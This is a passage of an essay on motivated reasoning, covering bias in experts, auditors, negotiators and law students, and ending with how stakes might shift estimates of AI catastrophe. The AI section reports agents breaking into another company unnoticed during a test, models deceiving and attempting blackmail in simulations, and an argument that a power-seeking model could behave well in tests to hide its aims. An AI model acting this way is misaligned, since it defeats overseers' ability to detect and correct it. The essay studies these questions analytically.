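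The ratings of people who didn't know the result served as an impartial standard, because these people could not have favoured the study for its conclusion. Earlier research had the problem that nobody can say what the correct rating of a study is on a seven-point scale. Here the researchers only needed to measure how much knowing the result changed the ratings.

Hiding the result would not by itself separate preferences from beliefs. Ben had no preference about the dam, yet his confidence in the testing firm fell from 50 to 34 percent when he learned what it had found. Preferences and beliefs therefore had to be measured separately. If two people think a policy equally likely to work, but the one who supports it rates a favourable study higher, their beliefs about whether it works can't explain the difference. Celniker and Ditto found that preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings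 independently.

Celniker had developed the method in his dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022). As its title suggests, hiding a study's results until people have judged its quality can reduce partisan bias as well as reveal it.

The finding is probably the best evidence so far that wishes affect how partisans judge research, but it has two weaknesses. One is that questionnaires measure beliefs imprecisely. For example, a supporter and an opponent of a policy might both rate its effectiveness as 5 on a seven-point scale even if the supporter is 75 percent sure that it works and the opponent 65 percent sure. A statistical analysis would treat their beliefs as equal and could attribute the effect of the 10-percentage-point difference to their preferences, which would exaggerate the influence of wishes.

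The other weakness could make wishes look less important than they are. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may believe a policy works because they want it to work, or want it because they believe it works. A prior belief may therefore be the product of an earlier motive. If the engineer has earned bonuses on dams like this for ten years, those bonuses may have shaped what she now believes about the design. Someone who adjusts for her current beliefs before looking for an effect of the bonus will remove any bias from those ten years from the result.

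### News that should not change anyone's trust

Economists instead build each question around what the participant already believes. In experiments on trust in news sources, a participant first answers a factual question with a number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose she is asked what share of old dams need major repairs, and she answers 30 percent. A source then tells her that the true share is higher. The source is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and she has to judge which it is.

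By her own account, there is a 50 percent chance that the true share is above 30 percent, so a truthful source had a 50 percent chance of telling her "higher". A lying source would tell her "higher" whenever the true share was lower, which also has a 50 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the message should leave her trust in the source at 50 percent. The same is true for someone whose answer was 5 percent or 80 percent, because each person's message compares the true share with her own answer. If people trust the source more when they like the message, their prior beliefs about the subject can't be the reason.

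Researchers asked Americans such questions about politically charged subjects, including immigration and climate change, and people trusted the sources more when the message suited their party.

This conclusion depends on people giving their true midpoint. Suppose the engineer answers 30 percent but really thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the share is higher. A truthful source then had a 60 percent chance of telling her it is higher, and a lying source had a 40 percent chance. After hearing that message, she should think there is a 60 percent chance that the source is truthful. People who shade their first answers towards what their party would like could therefore produce or hide some of the effect, even if they judge the source fairly.

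### Feelings as evidence

The experiments on news and on hidden results test for judgments that a person's prior beliefs and the visible evidence cannot explain. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) argue that people's own feelings also give them evidence, which experimenters don't see. When people adopt a goal, events that help or hinder it feel better or worse than they expected, a difference called an affective prediction error. If people treat these feelings as information, two groups with identical prior beliefs but opposite goals can see the same visible evidence and reach opposite conclusions while both follow Bayes' rule.

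Suppose the engineer reads an unclear report on the foundation and feels unexpectedly relieved. If she assumes that such relief is twice as likely when a foundation is sound as when it is not, she should double her odds that this one is sound. A colleague who hopes to find a defect is disappointed by the same report. He might conclude that the dam is in worse condition than the report suggests, or in better condition, depending on what he thinks disappointment indicates. Melnikoff and Strohminger argue that the feelings that come with a goal systematically favour the conclusion that suits it.

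Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to rerun the analyses of the five experiments behind this claim on the original data. They fully reproduced the first two after rewriting part of the code, which seemed incomplete. The findings of the first three held up when they included participants originally excluded for failing attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth experiment, because the folder with its name seemed to contain the fifth, and they reproduced the fifth only in part. Borghi and Shankar consider the original evidence compelling. Their check makes calculation errors less likely in the experiments they could reproduce, but because they collected no new data, it can't show whether the effect would appear again with other people.

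If Melnikoff and Strohminger are right, Kunda's reply is weaker than it seemed, because assigning goals at random can show that a goal caused people to disagree but not that anyone broke Bayes' rule. The tranquilliser experiment also becomes ambiguous, because a drug that dulls people's feelings would prevent hot reasoning but would also take evidence away from a Bayesian who relies on those feelings.

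The engineer's estimate could still be wrong. If she feels relieved because the report brings her bonus closer, she might feel just as relieved about a defective foundation. The likelihood ratio of her relief would then be close to 1, so she should ignore the relief. She can combine her evidence by Bayes' rule and still misjudge how strong each piece is. Her client would be relying on an estimate that the bonus had lowered, whether or not a theorist would call her reasoning Bayesian.

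### Whether wishes can affect updating itself

A related dispute is about the stage of reasoning at which a wish can affect belief. Many psychologists have argued that people change their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Hutmacher and colleagues note that critics attribute at least some of this difference to statistical flaws in the experiments, which defenders of the finding deny. They also report a more basic objection from Sommer and colleagues (2024), who suggest that updating may be "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that people's goals cannot influence it. On this view, the engineer can choose which reports to open, how long to look for flaws and which method to use, but once she has judged how strong the evidence is, her belief changes accordingly, whatever she wants to be true.

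This fits Kunda's theory well, since biased search, selective scrutiny and the choice of inferential rules all happen before the final step. It also makes the engineer's bias easier to find. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent chance of a defect and thinks a high pressure reading is four times as likely at a defective dam as at a sound one. If Sommer and colleagues are right, she cannot sincerely accept both figures, see a high reading and stay at 20 percent unless she has other evidence to consider. A reviewer who disagrees with her conclusion should therefore be able to trace the disagreement to her starting figure, her likelihood ratio or evidence that one of them has left out.

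If the engineer uses a likelihood ratio of 2 and the reviewer uses 4, the engineer may have learned from experience that new gauges often read high, or she may have gone looking for a reason to think so. Finding the difference doesn't show which explanation is right, but the reviewer can now check how often new gauges read high, which is easier than working out what the engineer wanted.

### What different estimates reveal about a stake

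After reviewing these disputes, Hutmacher and colleagues have no doubt that motivated reasoning exists, and they think wishes and prior beliefs probably combine to bias judgments. They repeat a warning by Hennes and colleagues against explanations that are "too hot", which assume a motive without showing that it mattered, and those that are "too cold", which ignore motives. They also doubt that experiments alone can settle which biases are irrational. On one view, people with well-founded beliefs should examine contrary evidence more critically, as Ben did, while on another, people should judge a study's methods the same way whatever its results.

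The choice of standard matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a stake changed an estimate. Suppose the client compares the engineer with a colleague who has no bonus and finds that the engineer's estimate of the danger is lower. If bonuses bias engineers, he might expect this result in 90 percent of such pairs. But engineers who already trust a design may be more willing to work on it, so he might expect the same result in 60 percent of pairs even if bonuses have no effect. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. If the client began at even odds that bonuses bias engineers, he should now put the chance at 60 percent.

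He also has no good way of knowing that the second figure is 60 percent. If it were 85 percent, the ratio would be less than 1.1 and he would learn almost nothing from the comparison. With thousands of pairs, he could measure the gap between the two groups more precisely, but he still would not know how much of it existed before anyone received a bonus.

He would learn more by recording the same engineers' estimates before and after offering bonuses to half of them, chosen at random. The other half would show how much estimates change without bonuses. If the engineers offered bonuses lowered their estimates more than the rest did, differences in experience could not easily explain it. He would still have to check that they believed their new figures and were not just telling him what he wanted to hear.

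Even if the bonus clearly affected the engineer's estimate, that would not show whose estimate was closer to the truth. Suppose she would have said 2 percent without a bonus and says 1 percent with one, while her colleague says 6 percent because the dams he repaired were unusually bad. The bonus accounts for only 1 of the 5 percentage points between them. If the real chance of failure is 2 percent, the bonus has biased her, but his estimate is further from the truth.

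## Professionals whose judgments have a paying side

The engineer's client could measure a bonus's effect by choosing at random who gets one. Psychologists have run much the same test on experts who assess how dangerous an offender is. In US courts, prosecutors and defence lawyers each pay for such assessments, and their experts often disagree about the same offender. But as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers look for experts who they think will support their case, so the two sides' experts would disagree even if payment biased nobody.

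### Four offenders and two sides

Daniel Murrie, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the experts to sides themselves. In an experiment published in 2013, they gave practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests of risk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts returned weeks later for paid work, met a real lawyer and all scored the same four offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

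*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports that the researchers paid 108 experts, and that those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If each group's scores for an offender follow a bell curve of the same width, the average prosecution expert's score would be higher than those of about 80 percent of the defence experts. Popular Science's *Researchers Expose Troubling Bias In Forensic Psychology* (2013) gives the number of experts as 99. The blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013) says the researchers dropped four people who had suspected the deception, which would explain only part of the difference.

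The size of the effect depended on the test. The PCL-R measures psychopathy, and the evaluator must judge, for example, whether an offender is "glib" or "superficially charming". The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence, mostly from facts such as age and past convictions. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* reports that the two groups' Static-99R scores differed significantly for only one of the four offenders. The experts therefore favoured their own side more when the test left more to their judgment, as the plausibility constraint predicts.

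These averages don't show how many of the experts were biased. A few experts who leaned heavily towards their side could produce the same average as many who leaned slightly, and Murrie said that some were not biased. He also said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun", which fits the illusion of objectivity.

### Choosing a comparison group

Even a mechanical test leaves some room for judgment. To turn a Static-99R score into a probability, the evaluator has to choose which group of past offenders to compare the offender with, just as the engineer has to choose which dams to count. Caroline Chevalier and her colleagues surveyed 109 experts about how they report these scores. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour practices that make the risk look as low as possible, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial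 Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Two evaluators could therefore give an offender the same score and still tell the court different probabilities.

The survey can't show that working for the defence caused these preferences. An expert who already believes that few offenders reoffend may get more work from defence lawyers.

Choosing a comparison group also matters in pay negotiations. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study in which they and a colleague asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were comparable to their own. They concluded that the answers reflected a self-serving bias. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the negotiators may have answered strategically. A union that named only districts that paid well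 may have known that lower-paying ones were just as similar.

### Precedents for an auditor

Auditors have a paying side too, because the company whose accounts they check pays their fee. Salterio and Koonce (1997), in *The persuasiveness of audit evidence*, studied how auditors use precedents, meaning other companies' treatment of similar transactions, when deciding whether to accept a client's accounting policy. Auditors generally followed the precedents when all of them supported one treatment, whatever the client wanted, but tended to favour the client's preferred treatment when the precedents were mixed.

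Unlike mixed precedents, which are ambiguous, uniform precedents leave little to interpret. If the auditors had been willing to say anything to keep a client, uniform precedents would not have stopped them. The result suggests that trained professionals work under a limit much like the one Kunda proposed.

It is less clear that the auditors who agreed with their clients were biased. If accounting practice allows either treatment, an auditor can reasonably accept the one the client has chosen. The engineer has no such defence, because her client's wishes have no bearing on how likely the dam is to fail.

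A survey of 181 practising auditors in Iran suggests how such agreement might come about. Badpa, Pourheidari and colleagues found that auditors who identified more with the client, and had more of an advocate's attitude, gave more weight to evidence in the client's favour and were more willing to accept the client's position. But these attitudes were not randomly assigned, and an auditor may identify with a client because its accounts have always been sound.

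### When lying looks like sincere bias

Both the forensic experts and the auditors leaned further towards the paying side when they had more room to do so. This may not mean that their beliefs had changed. A liar could ignore the evidence altogether, but Maurice Schweitzer and Christopher Hsee found in *Stretching the Truth* that people who knowingly misreport something also seem to stay within limits.

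Suppose the engineer privately believes that 2 percent is the best estimate, and that any figure from 1.5 to 2.5 percent is plausible. If she is willing to understate her estimate but not to give an implausible one, she tells her client 1.5 percent. If the plausible range runs from 0.5 to 5 percent, she tells him 0.5 percent. An engineer who had sincerely convinced herself of the lowest plausible figure would report the same numbers.

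Neither the difference between the two risk tests nor that between mixed and uniform precedents can show whether professionals believed what they reported. The experts in Murrie's study had met the lawyer they thought they were working for and may have hoped for more work. An auditor who privately prefers a different accounting treatment may accept the client's choice to avoid a quarrel.

Experts can also mislead people without giving a false number. In recent experiments, people with an incentive to persuade were more likely to describe a probability in words rather than numbers. An engineer who believes the chance of failure is 2 percent can tell her client that failure is "very unlikely", knowing he may take this to mean 0.2 percent.

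Researchers can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate answers, or by seeing what they do when acting on a false belief would cost them money.

### Guessing what a judge awarded

Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues did both in a series of experiments about a lawsuit. One person plays a motorcyclist who is suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of case material and guess how much a judge who read it awarded. They then have 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. If they fail, the driver pays the judge's award, which was $30,560. They make offers every five minutes, and each extra round costs both sides $5,000 in legal fees. The result determines how much real money they take home or how many points they get towards a course grade.

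*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier experiments in which plaintiffs guessed an award almost twice as high as defendants did. In the paper's own experiment, with 98 business students, the plaintiff's guess averaged $21,783 more than the defendant's among those who received no help, a difference equal to 71 percent of the actual award. Students earned a reward if their guess was close, so they had a reason to write down what they expected.

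Their bargaining is further evidence that they meant it. Let *P* be the award the plaintiff expects, *D* the award the defendant expects, and *f* the further fees each will pay if they never settle. The plaintiff should accept any offer above *P* − *f*, and the defendant should be willing to pay anything below *D* + *f*. A settlement that suits both exists only if

*P* − *f* < *D* + *f*, which means that *P* − *D* < 2*f*.

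At the first offer, five rounds of fees remain, so *f* is $25,000 and 2*f* is $50,000. By the second offer, 2*f* has fallen to $40,000. Pairs who never settled had an average gap of $41,800 between their guesses. Two people with that gap could find a settlement they both liked in the first round, but not later. Pairs who did settle had an average gap of $6,562. If students had privately expected similar awards and only written down different numbers, they would have had little reason to keep paying fees.

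Some people may be stubborn, which could make them both guess in their own favour and bargain badly. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports an experiment that tested this explanation by varying when people learned which side they were on. As Autor describes it, one group learned their role before reading the case. The other group read the case and guessed the award before learning their role, just before they negotiated. Both groups had the same incentives and should have included as many stubborn people as each other, but those who knew their role from the start more often failed to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original.

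Learning one's side late seems to reduce bias because people have already interpreted what they read by then. Tetlock's late warnings about accountability did not help, apparently for the same reason. The engineer's client could have her read the files and write down an estimate before he mentions a bonus.

These experiments provide better evidence of changed beliefs than the studies of forensic experts and auditors do, but the participants were students with modest stakes. Babcock and colleagues cite other research suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators are also susceptible.

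### Arguing for one side

The students in the lawsuit experiments played people who stood to gain or lose money, whereas lawyers argue on behalf of someone else. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 students at two leading US law schools. They worked in groups of three on a real insider trading case in which an appeals court had reversed a jury's conviction of Newman, a portfolio manager. Spamann randomly assigned one student in each group to argue for the government, one to argue for Newman, and one to play a Supreme Court justice.

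After the mock argument, the students predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. Fifty percent of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 40 percent of the justices and 20 percent of Newman's lawyers. Most of the students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier, but the gap between the two sides' lawyers was about the same among students who had known their role for five days.

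Spamann did not pay the students for correct predictions, but they had little reason to misreport their beliefs because the argument was over and their answers were anonymous. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that arguing for a side changes beliefs. As with Murrie's experts, the students may differ widely around the average. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points could exist even if 70 percent of the students were unbiased.

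The students' bias may not have come from a wish for their side to win. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", partly because earlier research found that the bias remains after people give up the role and no longer have a motive. A student who has just argued for Newman has Newman's arguments fresh in her mind, and they may influence her prediction even if she does not care who wins.

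*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* applies this idea to auditors. Suppose an auditor persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that she can help the company succeed. When she later reports on whether the company is likely to survive, those arguments come easily to mind. She may have made them because she wanted the fee, but they can bias her report even if she has stopped thinking about the fee.

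This makes it harder to say how a fee affects a professional's beliefs. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found in 2010 that practising lawyers' predictions also lean towards their own side, but those lawyers both earned a fee and spent months preparing one side's case. They may also have chosen cases they thought they would win. To isolate the effect of the fee, researchers would have to pay some advocates only if they won, pay others whether they won or lost, and have everyone argue for the same side.

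### Warnings and lists of weaknesses

Spamann also tested whether a reminder would help. In two semesters, half the students read a note before making their predictions. It said that they had been advocates and that the instructor now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". Their predictions still differed by 26 percentage points according to the side they had argued for, compared with 31 points among students who had learned their roles in class and read no reminder. The margins of error were 26 and 13 points respectively, so the experiment could have missed a substantial improvement.

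Other attempts to warn people have also failed to remove the bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013) describes a study in which people investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. Their roles biased their judgments even though the researchers told them to be fair and objective. Babcock and Loewenstein told negotiators about the bias beforehand. The negotiators then expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune, and the size of the bias did not change.

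A more specific instruction worked better. In the 1997 experiment, half the pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case.

| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 has a margin of error of about $12,000, so the list clearly reduced the bias but may not have removed it. The list, like the instruction to consider the opposite, could have worked by weakening the influence of a wish or by reminding people of arguments they had overlooked.

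Spamann also cites a 2018 study by Mark Schweizer, who asked people to estimate each input to a Bayesian calculation separately and then showed them the result. This eliminated the bias, though the participants were not lawyers. Before working out a probability, the engineer could likewise write down what share of dams like hers have a defect, and how often a high pressure reading occurs at defective and at sound dams. She could still choose convenient figures, but a reviewer could see which ones she chose.

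### Forecasts that may never come due

Researchers can detect this kind of bias without knowing the right answer. If they assign people to sides at random and the two groups give systematically different probabilities, at least one group must be wrong. They could therefore run Murrie's experiment on forecasts of a disaster that may never happen, and the size of the difference between the groups would be just as informative.

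It would be harder to find out whether the forecasters believed their figures. Babcock and her colleagues could reward accurate guesses because a judge had already made the award. The students in their study also had to bargain straight away, and false expectations soon cost them money. If someone gives too low a probability for a distant disaster, researchers would have no correct answer to reward, and they might never observe a costly choice because the person may never have to act on the estimate.

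Professionals also have records that limit what they can reasonably claim. The Static-99R relies on data about which past offenders committed another crime, and auditors can look up how other companies treated a transaction. Forecasters have no comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI, so they have to judge for themselves which other events are similar enough to compare, much as evaluators using the PCL-R have to judge who is superficially charming.

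Experience may not correct the bias even when people learn the outcome. Babcock and colleagues suspect that a litigant would have to lose many times before she doubted her own judgment, because she could always blame an unfair judge. A forecaster whose question never resolves doesn't even find out whether she was wrong.

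## How far stakes could move an estimate of AI catastrophe

No AI system has wiped out humanity or permanently taken control from it, so there is almost no direct evidence of how often advanced AI leads to that outcome.

There is plenty of indirect evidence, including long written arguments, analogies, tests of existing AI models and a growing list of incidents. Most of it is ambiguous, since informed people read the same test or incident in opposite ways. Kunda's theory predicts that evidence this plentiful and ambiguous leaves a lot of room for bias, because an estimator can find respectable reasons in it for many different priors. That doesn't mean she is biased, or that she has a stake at all.

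### Opposite readings of the same evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The researchers running the test had not known about the break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that it involved 700 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, people who expect an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. This incident and others like it brought their fears to widespread attention.

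A pessimist can point out that the agents pursued their goal in a way their developers neither intended nor noticed. An optimist can reply that people did find out, and that within two months the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were talking about slowing down.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives reasons for both readings. Joe Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of AI. He calls early failures of this kind warning shots and regards them as important evidence that developers' methods don't reliably make AI systems safe. He also expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, which could prevent worse failures. One incident can therefore raise an estimate of how likely AI systems are to misbehave and lower an estimate of how likely people are to fail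 to stop them.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Carlsmith argues that a capable system seeking power would have a reason to behave well in tests, because developers release systems that pass. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 30 percent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety, and someone who began with a 20 percent estimate of danger should lower it to about 8 percent. If dangerous models can recognise the test and also pass 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. The new estimate therefore depends on how well the person thinks a model could hide its aims, which the test doesn't measure.

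People who agree about what a test shows can still disagree about the future. In Anthropic's simulated experiments, models have deceived people and attempted blackmail. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that these experiments don't show that today's systems pose an immediate threat of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, also considers the risk from current models low. Yet he puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

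Forecasters also interpreted the behaviour of companies in opposite ways. In 2026 Anthropic chose to withhold a model called Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how a panel of AI experts and other forecasters used this decision to predict when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. Some took it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, so governments would soon step in. Others argued that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action.

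### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran the newest large survey of them. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. When it combined three versions of its question about catastrophe, 51 percent of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

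The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe in terms of deaths and asked panelists to assume that AI would progress either slowly or rapidly by 2030. In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Survey | Outcome | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
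| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026, slow progress | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |

The two medians of 10 percent are for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes a disaster that 85 percent of people survive, but excludes an AI takeover that does not kill many people. The AI Impacts definition does the reverse, and its question sets no deadline.

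Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would be catastrophic. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he describes the typical view in the AI Impacts survey as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers' estimates also included futures in which humans survive but lose power, so his version makes the survey sound more alarming. He may have been shortening a clumsy question for television.

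Someone who wants to play down the danger can find accurate figures too. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, since a person can put the risk at 10 percent and worry more about something else. But someone with a preferred conclusion could stop searching at either figure.

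Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 percent, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

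Stakes alone can't plausibly explain the gap between LeCun's estimate of 0.01 percent and Yampolskiy's of 99.9 percent. As odds, these are 1 to 9,999 and 999 to 1, which differ by a factor of about 10 million. If the two would have agreed without any stake, and opposite stakes had moved them equally far in opposite directions, each stake would have had to change the odds by a factor of about 3,000. Mayraz's price experiment implied a factor of about 1.4. Different definitions and prior beliefs must account for most of the gap, unless a stake can shift the odds repeatedly during a long argument.

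Stakes could account for differences between estimates near the middle. Estimates of 5 percent and 10 percent have odds that differ by a factor of 2.1. That whole difference could arise if one person's stakes lowered their odds by a factor of 1.45 and the other's raised them by the same factor.

### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

People who work for AI developers may own shares in them, and their careers depend on the industry's growth. A low estimate of the risk of catastrophe protects both, and makes it easier to keep doing work that might otherwise seem reckless. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) says that the leading developers need to raise another $20 billion every year, and have to show investors growing revenue to do it.

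Competition between AI companies adds pressure to keep building, but it may also weaken the motive to deny the danger. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand what is at stake but "are locked in a race to get there first". An employee who thinks a less careful company would build the same system anyway can use that belief to justify her job, even if she thinks the risk is 30 percent.

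People who warn about AI also have something to gain from a high estimate, which can attract funding, give them standing for having seen the danger, and confirm that they have spent their lives well. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of an earlier AI Impacts survey and discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

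Some people disclose such influences. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, a discussion of a small 2021 survey, admits that high estimates make his work seem more important. Carlsmith writes that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who are "*heavily* selected for being concerned". He expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct, and adds that the same selection applies to him.

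Many people have stakes on both sides. Hubinger's employer sells AI systems, which gives him a reason to hope that they are safe, but his job is to make them safe, and that job matters more if they are dangerous. This second stake weakens his estimate of over 10 percent as evidence against the influence of money. The same may be true of Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who gives at least 10 percent for extinction according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The two estimates show that people who work for a developer don't always give a tiny figure, but we can't tell from them what either man would have said if he had worked elsewhere.

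Almost everyone has a reason to hope that AI won't kill them. If dread works as it did in the experiments with electric shocks, it pushes estimates of catastrophe down, even among people whose careers push their estimates up. Hope for what AI could achieve, such as cures for cancer, also pushes estimates down. Past statements can push either way, because changing sides would be embarrassing. LeCun has publicly called fears of a takeover overblown, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

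Some of these pressures affect what people say without changing what they believe. Coxon claims that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Another commenter on the 2021 survey admitted to unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities that powerful AI would arrive soon when talking to people who seemed likely to be put off by high ones. Someone else in that discussion suggested that this happens because a person who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while one who calls it probable sounds like a crank.

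Researchers can't find out what people really believe about extinction by paying them for accuracy, as Mayraz did with the price of wheat. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is *p*, reports *r*, and receives a prize of 1 − *r*² if humanity survives. Nobody can collect a prize if it doesn't. Her expected prize is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²),

which is largest when *r* is zero, whatever she believes. Payments could work for a catastrophe with survivors, but they might have to wait until 2100.

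### Comparing estimates by employer

If stakes influence estimates of AI catastrophe, those estimates might differ between employers. They did in the 2021 survey that Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent to several groups working on AI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a mean answer of 80 percent among MIRI staff and about 21 percent among OpenAI staff.

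The odds implied by these two averages differ by a factor of 15. If MIRI's stake had multiplied its staff's odds by 3, and OpenAI's had divided its staff's odds by 3, the stakes would account for a factor of 9 but not the rest. The whole gap could also exist without any bias, because MIRI attracts people who already believe that AI is extremely dangerous, and such people might refuse to work for a developer.

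Self-selection alone can create a large gap between the risk estimates of AI safety staff and those of other researchers. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, of whom half think the risk is 2 percent and half think it is 40 percent. Ten percent of the unworried half take jobs in AI safety, as do 50 percent of the worried half. The safety staff then consist of 50 unworried and 250 worried people, with an average estimate of 34 percent. The remaining 700 researchers average 16 percent. The averages differ by 18 percentage points, even though no one's job changed their estimate.

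The 2021 survey was also small, with 44 respondents, and only five of the 27 who named an employer worked at MIRI. A similar survey of 75 people, of whom only one named MIRI, found a mean estimate of 23 percent and a median of 10 percent for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger thought that its answer options might have lowered the estimates, because they included fourteen choices below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent. Respondents to his own survey knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, which may have raised their estimates.

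In a more recent comparison, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 about whether AI could automate AI research and so improve itself faster and faster. Researchers at the leading developers found explosive growth more plausible than academics did. This difference is hard to attribute to a stake, because it's unclear which answer a shareholder should want. Explosive growth could make the company enormously valuable, but it could also make its products much harder to control. The difference could also have many other explanations, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through recommendations or personal connections.

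People can also select themselves into a sample by choosing which events to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent in answer to a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the kind of people who attend such events, and partly to differences between the questions and the time between the surveys.

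The AI Impacts survey has selection problems of its own. About 10 percent of the people it contacted responded. Portfolio reports that it probably under-represents staff at the leading developers, because those companies now publish less in the venues it drew on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI experts may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that the wording of a question can matter a great deal. In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but only by 2098 that every occupation could be automated. The answers to these two similar questions differ by 56 years, although the respondents' stakes were the same.

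No study has isolated the effect of a stake on estimates of AI catastrophe. A stake could help explain the differences found between employers, but self-selection could account for all of them.

### Six small shifts in one estimate

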